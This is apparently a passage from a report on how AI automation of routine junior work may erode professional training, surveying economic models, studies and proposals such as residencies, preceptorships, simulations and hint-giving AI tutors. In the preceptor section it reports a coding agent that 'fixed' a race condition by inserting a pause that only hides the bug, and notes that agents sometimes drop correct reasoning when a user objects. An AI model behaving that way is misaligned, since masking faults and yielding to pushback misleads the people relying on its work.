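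Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that junior employment fell about 9 percent at firms that adopted AI, which is between these two figures. But they compared junior employment at all adopting firms with that at other firms, while Ide's calculation is about how many novices the most skilled experts train. Both projections also date from 2024, when AI could do much less. If the actual gains are larger, training would have to fall further to cancel them.

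### Tacit knowledge, borrowing and wages

These models assume, among other things, that novices learn from routine work beside an expert. Ide's main model treats every routine task as equally instructive, which is clearly too simple. The trainee accountant who no longer types up bank statements, for example, doesn't think she has lost anything. Ide acknowledges that automating tasks that teach nothing needn't slow growth, so the estimates would be too high if AI mostly takes over such tasks.

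*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models expertise as a mix of theory and practice, with theory mattering more in fields such as theoretical physics and practice mattering more in fields such as entrepreneurship. Practice also teaches people to check work, so the supply of checkers eventually runs out if AI does the routine tasks. The paper suggests that simulations could provide the practice instead. But people would then pay to practise, whereas they used to earn money while learning, so somebody would still have to cover the cost.

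*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) reports that, around the arrival of generative AI, the extra pay people get for each year of schooling fell, while the extra pay for each year of early-career experience rose. We would expect this if AI can supply textbook knowledge but not the judgment people gain by working. The second change also suggests that the first years of experience have become more valuable, which would raise the ceiling in Garicano and Rayo's model. However, firms that hire fewer beginners may be choosing more able ones, whose pay would rise faster anyway.

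The assumption that novices can't borrow is roughly right for training at work but not for education in general. Many students borrow to pay for degrees, even though lenders can't repossess them. Governments often back these loans, and the money goes to a university, which doesn't compete with its graduates' future employers. A trainee would find it much harder to persuade a lender to fund a law partner's time. The partner's teaching is difficult to specify in a contract, and a court would struggle to decide whether the trainee had received it.

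The assumption of a zero wage seems less realistic, since new lawyers and bankers earn far more than that. Ide interprets a zero wage broadly, as low pay for very long hours, and points out that junior bankers often work 100 to 110 hours a week. McKinsey accepts about 0.6 percent of applicants and Boston Consulting Group about 1 percent. Such intense competition could mean that novices would pay for these jobs if they could or, more simply, that the firms pay well and select carefully.

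If pay could adjust freely, firms would respond to AI by offering beginners less and keep hiring them. That doesn't seem to have happened. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young workers, while pay trends differed little between age groups or between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Something evidently keeps beginners' pay from falling, but it could be minimum wages, fixed pay scales or a reluctance to offend recruits rather than the limit Ide describes. Firms also may not want more beginners at any realistic wage.

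### A simulated firm

Catrinescu also simulates a firm with junior and senior staff from the 2020s to 2050. In the simulation, AI first takes over tasks that someone has written down, which are mostly the juniors' work, so the firm cuts junior jobs until 2027. AI then gradually takes over more of the seniors' judgment. Juniors with AI can then do work that used to need a senior, at about a third of the cost, so their share of the staff rises from 58 percent to 66 percent by 2035.

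These juniors don't become experts, because in the simulation people develop senior skills only on tasks that AI can't do, and those tasks become rarer. The firm runs short of seniors in 2032. It fails to cover 1.5 percent of its work by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050.

The simulation illustrates an argument and is not evidence about real firms. Catrinescu set firms' pace of AI adoption in advance, and calls the speed at which AI absorbs experts' judgment the model's least identified parameter. The result also depends largely on the assumption that nobody can learn senior skills on tasks AI can do. But a firm could have juniors do some of those tasks by hand, as airlines have pilots fly manually in a simulator.

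Still, the simulation shows how junior hiring could recover even if training does not. A manager who looked only at headcount and output in 2030 would see plenty of juniors and no lost output, and could miss that they were not being trained as before.

### Why firms reduce training

A firm might train fewer people because AI has made it unprofitable to train specialists it still needs, or because it expects to need fewer specialists. Only the first case is a failure of the training bargain. If demand for a specialty is falling, training fewer people for it may be the right decision.

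Gschwendt and Schilter (2026), in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, used an experiment to separate the two reasons for reduced training. Lower demand for the occupation accounted for more than two-thirds of the average reduction. The rest came from firms cutting training even though they still needed specialists. This second share was substantially larger when AI automated a high proportion of an occupation's tasks, and in jobs that were more routine or more exposed to AI.

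This is more direct evidence about employers' choices than the theoretical models provide, and it suggests that Becker's problem explains only part of the cut in training. The models may be most relevant to occupations like junior legal or accounting jobs, where AI can do much of the routine work. But employers can also misjudge how many specialists they will need, and they may not find out for years.

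### Will AI still need human checkers?

A graduate hired in December 2026 might become a senior professional around 2036. If AI can check its own work better than any person by then, the years spent teaching that graduate to check AI's work may be wasted. In Garicano and Rayo's terms, the floor would have reached the ceiling, and a senior would have no expertise that anyone would pay for.

AI is improving fast enough to make this a serious objection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27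 hours on newer, harder tasks. If the trend continued, it would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, by the autumn of 2028.

That would be long before today's recruits are senior, but it wouldn't by itself make checkers unnecessary. If a model succeeds half the time, someone or something still has to tell which results are good. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers can be tested automatically, but there is often no such test for a valuation, a diagnosis or a contract. METR also finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the lack of a test may not protect experts for long.

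In October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is good evidence that even an organisation with excellent models and strong reasons to automate hasn't removed people from the work. But a person who steers the AI may tell it what to build without being able to find faults in the result. The figure also describes a single moment, and people may be involved in far fewer changes a year from now.

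Other studies of programmers suggest that output now depends on more than coding speed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Review is a likely bottleneck, though testing and decisions about what to release could also slow releases.

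A shortage of reviewers makes them more valuable today, which should encourage firms to train more of them, but it also gives firms a strong reason to automate reviewing. In He's study, the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise as output doubled, so faster production didn't obviously lead to worse code, though this measure misses faults that developers didn't notice.

People may still have to check some work even if AI is very capable. Courts hold lawyers responsible for their filings, and a client has to decide which risks are acceptable. But these duties might require far fewer experts than professions train now, and perhaps experts with different skills. So the objection is a better argument for training fewer novices than for training none.

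If firms train people they turn out not to need, they lose the cost of the training. But if they stop hiring novices in 2027 and discover in 2033 that they do need experts, who take ten years to train, the first new ones won't be ready until 2043. By then many of the people who could have taught them will have retired.

Whether training is worth the risk depends on how likely experts are to still be needed. Suppose it costs $100,000 to train a novice, and the expert would be worth $400,000 in today's money if AI still needs human checkers, but nothing extra otherwise. Training is then worthwhile if the chance that checkers will be needed is above 25 percent. But if the firm has to give the expert half of that value in higher pay to keep rivals from hiring them away, the chance must be above 50 percent for the firm to profit. Between 25 and 50 percent, training the novice would benefit the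 economy but lose the firm money.

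## Proposals for training novices alongside AI

When training a novice would benefit the economy but lose the firm money, either someone else has to pay or the training has to become cheaper. A residency scheme would change who pays. Assigned mentors, practice without AI, simulations and AI tutors that withhold answers mostly leave the cost with the employer but are meant to teach more per hour. By late 2026 some law schools, law firms and banks had started using parts of these proposals, but hardly anyone had measured whether novices could then do better work on their own.

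### A residency for other professions

In *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* (Brookings, January 2026), Molly Kinder, who studies how AI affects work, proposes that other professions train novices the way hospitals train doctors. Medical residents treat real patients from the start, while senior doctors coach them and gradually give them more independence. In law, a resident would sit in on negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and slowly take the lead in cases, and a mentor would discuss each decision with the resident afterwards.

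American hospitals can afford residents partly because the government helps pay for them. Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, paid an estimated $21.2 billion for residency training in fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Graduate Medical Education, 2025* (2025). Part of this is a direct payment towards residents' pay, supervisors' salaries and administration:

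Direct payment = number of residents × amount per resident × Medicare's share of patient days

A hospital with 100 residents, an allowance of $150,000 for each and Medicare patients on 40 percent of its patient days would receive $6 million. Medicare also makes an indirect payment because care costs more in teaching hospitals, where residents may order extra tests, for example. It adds a percentage to what the hospital receives for the operating costs of each Medicare inpatient stay:

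Addition = 1.35 × [(1 + residents per bed)^0.405 − 1]

With one resident for every four beds, the addition is about 12.8 percent. Nationally, the direct payments came to about $52,000 per resident and the indirect ones to about $121,000, for a total of roughly $173,000 a year. Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, provides another $4.7 billion through 31 states, according to the Congressional Research Service.

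Law firms and banks have no public insurer to share their training costs. They also have no equivalent of the accreditation that Medicare requires, which gives hospitals a reason to meet an outside standard. American doctors need residency training before they can practise independently, so most stay until they finish, whereas a junior banker can leave for a competitor at any time.

Kinder doesn't think taxpayers should fund residencies in well-paid professions. Firms that automate away entry-level jobs would instead pay into a shared fund, and foundations could pay for common curricula. The most similar existing scheme is in Britain, where larger employers pay a payroll levy that they can reclaim only by spending it on approved training.

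It would be hard to decide which firms owe money to Kinder's fund. Firms have reduced junior jobs mostly by hiring less, and economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI. A firm that never advertises a job leaves no record that it automated the work. A levy on every large employer would avoid this problem, but some of the money would pay for training that firms would have provided anyway.

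Medicare also shows how a funding formula can become outdated. Congress capped most hospitals' funded places at the number of residents they trained in 1996, and the amount per resident still usually depends on costs in the mid-1980s, adjusted for inflation. Niskanen Center's *More doctors where they're needed* (2026) argues that the formula disadvantages rural and small programmes and keeps residencies away from the places that most need doctors. A fund for professions that AI is changing would have to adapt much faster.

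The case for the residency model rests on its long use in medicine. Medical Economics (2026) describes it as a built-in defence against the loss of entry-level work, because residents get repeated cases, feedback and growing responsibility. But funding a trainee's place doesn't guarantee that anyone will let the trainee practise. The surgical residents who hardly touched the robot's controls were also in residency programmes.

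Medical residents also do a great deal of work that hospitals need, and Medicare doesn't reduce its payments to account for the income they bring in. A legal resident who mostly watches negotiations would earn the firm much less, so a legal residency could cost more than a medical one. No other profession appears to have tried such a residency in response to AI.

### Senior engineers as preceptors

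Microsoft executives Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman propose in the opinion piece *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* that software companies assign juniors to preceptors, senior engineers whose job includes teaching them. Hanselman got the idea from his wife, who had a preceptor as a student nurse, according to LeadDev's *A model for growing the next generation of developers* (2026).

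Under one proposal, each preceptor would teach three to five juniors on a real product team for at least a year. Juniors would direct coding agents, then analyze and debug the resulting code with the preceptor. The coding assistant would have a mode that asks the junior questions before writing code, and preceptors could read the chat logs to see what each junior had misunderstood.

Russinovich and Hanselman give an example of what a preceptor could teach. A program was crashing because of a race condition, a bug that appears only when parts of a program happen to run in the wrong order. The agent responded by inserting a short pause. A pause can make such a crash too rare to show up in tests without removing the bug, so a junior might well accept the fix. When an engineer challenged the agent, it withdrew its explanation. But agents sometimes also abandon correct reasoning when a user objects,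 so a junior can't tell whether an agent was right just by arguing with it. A preceptor could ask the junior what the pause was supposed to do and how they would check.

This training would take up senior engineers' time. Software teams have commonly had about ten juniors for each technical lead. At that ratio, 40 juniors need four leads, but under this proposal they would need between 8 and 14 preceptors. Russinovich and Hanselman accept that juniors will reduce a team's output at first, and they told LeadDev that this could be hard to justify to investors. Hospitals accept a similar burden because preceptors help them keep nurses who are expensive to replace.

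McKinsey's *Building expertise in the age of AI* argues that firms have another reason to pay for training, because judgment built on a firm's own cases is partly specific to that firm and so worth less to a competitor. This is true of knowing how one company's software fits together, but a programmer who has learned to recognise a race condition can use that skill at other companies too.

Some people in the industry think juniors need less of a subsidy than this. Willison (2026) quotes an account of a retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks, where participants concluded that juniors are more profitable than ever because AI gets them through their unproductive early months faster. If so, companies have a good reason to keep hiring them. But a junior who is profitable with AI may still be unable to tell when a pause has hidden a bug rather than fixed it.

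Nobody appears to have published a trial of preceptorship for programmers who work with AI. The best support is indirect. For example, young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. The programme could easily fail if companies announce it but continue to promote seniors for what they ship, since a senior with AI gives up more output by spending an afternoon teaching. Hanselman wants juniors to feel free to ask anything, but they may ask less if the person assessing them can read every question in the chat logs, much as some pilots avoid flying by hand because software might flag their mistakes.

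### Practice without AI

The psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that people learn skills through practice, so handing the practice to AI will almost certainly harm learning. An employer can protect practice by requiring novices to show they can do a task before they get AI for it, or by having them regularly do it unaided. A profession may need both measures, as aviation does, because early practice builds the skill and later practice maintains it.

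Several recent studies support this, though not all of them found harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had solved problems with AI help did worse and gave up more readily once it was gone. In a task on fractions, participants had little reason to learn, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, because the researchers told the AI group that they could ask ChatGPT for answers and nobody's pay depended on getting the problems right. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and similarly found that students spent less time on maths problems and learned less from them after ChatGPT appeared.

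*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) tested when students working on mathematical proofs should get access to AI. Researchers randomly assigned some students to get access earlier than others. Those students got higher marks on homework done with AI, but the groups did not differ significantly on the next exam, which everyone took without it.

The University of Chicago Law School banned phones, tablets and laptops from core first-year classes from autumn 2026, according to TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools Tell Students to Put AI Away* (2026). Its wider strategy also restricts devices in exams and includes teaching practical AI skills, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Chicago U law school bans AI use in classes*. The American law firm Carlton Fields prohibits generative AI for research and writing. In *Why One Law Firm Is Bucking the Tide and Prohibiting Gen AI*, Winders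 (2026) argues that lawyers get their strength from hard work, and that clients and courts lose the benefit of immersive research when lawyers prompt an AI instead. Neither the school nor the firm appears to have published results.

With protected practice, the employer gives up the hours AI would have saved. If a memo takes a junior two hours with AI and eight without, writing one a week unaided takes six extra hours, or 15 percent of a 40-hour week. Ropes & Gray already lets first-year associates count hours spent learning AI tools towards their targets, and a firm could credit unaided work the same way.

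Without that credit, juniors may quietly use AI to meet a deadline. A classroom ban doesn't stop students from using AI at home. Unaided practice also helps little if nobody checks it or if the task doesn't teach anything.

### Simulated cases and known outcomes

Bank of America is using simulations to develop judgment that junior bankers used to gain from routine work, according to McKinsey. "We've got to give people the experiences in a simulated way quickly," said Josh Bronstein, the bank's head of global talent. McKinsey gives no results from the programme.

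Old cases make good simulations because the teacher already knows how they ended. A bank could give a trainee a loan application from 2015, exactly as the lender saw it, and ask whether to approve it and why. The trainee would then learn whether the borrower repaid. In one afternoon, the trainee could see the outcomes of 20 loans, which the lenders had waited years to learn.

Trainees can also draw the wrong lesson from outcomes. If a loan has a 5 percent chance of default and the interest rate covers that risk, the bank should approve it, yet about one in 20 such loans will default. A trainee who sees only a few cases might learn to reject good borrowers. Teachers therefore need to show many cases and explain what an expert would have decided with the information available at the time.

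McKinsey also describes an encouraging experiment in which first-year medical students spent five days answering AI-written case questions with automated feedback. They then outperformed second-year students at the diagnoses they had practised, and still did so two weeks later. This is evidence that AI-written cases can teach lasting skills, but the comparison favoured the first-years because they had just trained on exactly what the exam tested.

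Employers can also build exercises from current work. At one real estate firm, an AI agent wrote more comprehensive market assessments than a junior could. The firm still had juniors walk the neighbourhoods, study the traffic and write their own assessments, then compare them with the agent's. McKinsey calls this the answer-key model and suggests measuring juniors' progress by how much the gap between their answers and the AI's narrows.

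Scoring juniors against the AI could reward mis-skilling, because the gap also narrows when a junior learns to imitate the AI, including its mistakes. Old cases with confirmed outcomes give teachers a better standard.

In another kind of exercise, teachers plant errors in AI output and ask novices to find them. The score has to include false alarms. Suppose two juniors each review 100 contract summaries, 20 of which contain a planted error:

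| | Errors found (of 20) | Sound summaries flagged (of 80) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior A | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| Junior B | 14 | 4 | 78% |

Junior A finds more errors but may simply distrust everything, and would create much unnecessary work for colleagues. Junior B is more discerning but still misses six errors. Counting only the errors each one found would not show that they need different teaching.

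Simulations are expensive to prepare, but employers can reuse them, and a professional body could share one set of cases among many small firms. Their main weakness is that someone has already chosen the case and collected the documents, so a trainee who does well on the 2015 loans may still not know what to ask a real borrower who leaves something out.

### AI tutors that withhold answers

An AI tutor can give a learner hints at any hour for very little money. The best-known test is a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025).

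In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes, books or AI. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4, and a third group had a GPT-4 tutor with instructions to give hints one step at a time without revealing the whole answer. Teachers had given the tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The table shows estimated average scores out of 100, using figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

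| Group | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65 | 32 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and had no clear effect on exam scores, with an uncertainty range from about three points worse to two points better. The tutor therefore avoided most of the harm but taught students little or nothing beyond what they learned from their books.

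Students misjudged both tools. Those who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor believed they had done significantly better on the exam. An employer that asked its juniors whether an AI tutor was helping would probably get too favourable an answer.

The experiment can't show that withholding answers made the difference, because the tutor also had the correct solutions. The ordinary chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time, but Bastani and colleagues think its errors hurt learning less than students' reliance on it for answers. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but students could still ask it for answers.

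*AI Cosmos* suggests that withholding answers is not enough. A team at Tsinghua University compared an ordinary chatbot, the same model acting as a teacher, and the team's own system, in which AI agents play different roles in a structured exercise. Programmers who used this system could also run and debug code in it.

| Group | Law: average gain in points | Programming: average final score |
|---|---|---|
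| Ordinary chatbot | 15.7 | 61.5 |
| Chatbot acting as a teacher | 18.5 | 49.8 |
| AI Cosmos | 22.8 | 68.0 |

The law results cover 37 students per group, and the programming results cover only 17 to 19. The overall differences between groups were not statistically significant in law (p = 0.057) or programming (p = 0.20), though in law the difference between AI Cosmos and the ordinary chatbot was significant (p = 0.018). At a four-week follow-up with 18 law students per group, the differences were smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

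In the programming trial, neither the chatbot teacher nor AI Cosmos gave complete solutions, yet students who used the chatbot teacher scored lowest and those who used AI Cosmos scored highest. If the difference isn't due to chance, programmers may learn more from running and repairing their own code than from only discussing it with a chatbot. Every participant also had to solve some problems on their own during training, which may be why the ordinary chatbot did less damage here than in the Turkish school. Like the law trial, this one had no group that studied without AI.

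Teaching people to use a chatbot well may work better than restricting it. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) ran two randomised trials with about 300 econometrics students in Chile, who all had access to an assistant built from course materials. Emails encouraging students to use it did not change their midterm results. Three emails on how to use it as a tutor, with prompts for step-by-step reasoning and practice questions, raised final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. The gain came from questions that needed written reasoning, not from multiple choice.

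Such a tutor is harder to use in the workplace. In Turkey, teachers wrote out the solutions in advance, and staff checked that students didn't open other websites. At work, nobody has a solution ready for a contract a client has just sent, and a junior with a deadline can get the answer from an ordinary chatbot. Tutors are therefore better suited to past cases, which already have solutions, than to live work.

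### Can novices learn judgment by reviewing AI output?

Novices probably can't gain expertise by reviewing AI output alone, although nobody appears to have tested this directly on people entering a profession. PwC expects new hires to become reviewers almost immediately. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) warns that law could end up with people who can supervise AI output but lack the judgment to know when it is wrong.

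The customer-support agents who learned from an AI's suggestions are the best counterexample, but they got quick feedback from customers, which a junior who approves a contract summary does not get.

The Turkish students show how badly novices can do at reviewing. On problems that the ordinary chatbot always got right, its users' practice scores were an estimated 36 points higher than those of students without AI. On problems where it always made a logical error, their scores were about 9 points lower. Many of them evidently accepted wrong answers they would have avoided working alone. They also didn't learn from the chatbot's errors, since they did no better on the matching exam problems. But they weren't training to find errors, and they might have improved with feedback on each one.

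An employer could test this by randomly dividing recruits into two groups for six months. One group would review AI drafts with planted errors and learn after each draft what they had missed. The other would spend the same hours writing drafts without AI, also with feedback. Both groups would then review new drafts containing unfamiliar kinds of error, and write one without AI. If the reviewers did as well as the writers, PwC's approach would look sound. If the reviewers caught only the kinds of error they had practised on, they would have learned a checklist that would soon be out of date, because new AI models make different mistakes.

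Reviewing AI drafts, even when done well, gives juniors practice in only part of the work. By the time a junior sees a draft memo, the AI has chosen which question to answer, which documents to rely on and which arguments to drop. A junior who checks the memo's argument may never consider one that was left out. Reviewing also doesn't teach juniors to recover from their own mistakes or to get information out of a reluctant client.

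### Costs, evidence and what each proposal replaces

| Proposal | Main cost | Evidence | What it replaces from junior work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residency | Trainees' pay and supervisors' time | Long use in medicine, but apparently no trial in other professions | A paid place beside experts, with growing responsibility |
| Preceptors | One senior for every three to five juniors | Indirect, with no published trial | Feedback and tacit knowledge |
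| Practice without AI | Hours that AI would have saved | Several experiments on short-term learning, with mixed results | Doing the task from start to finish |
| Simulation | Preparing cases, which employers can reuse | Flight training and small medical studies | Varied cases and quick feedback |
| AI tutor | Software, plus experts' time to supply solutions | A large school experiment that found no loss and no gain | Hints from a colleague |

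An employer with little money could combine the cheaper proposals. Juniors would work through old cases without AI, turn to a tutor when they got stuck, and discuss a few of their answers with a senior each week. That would replace much of the practice and some of the feedback that juniors used to get from entry-level work. It wouldn't help graduates nobody hires. Of the five proposals, only a residency fund would pay employers to take on more of them.
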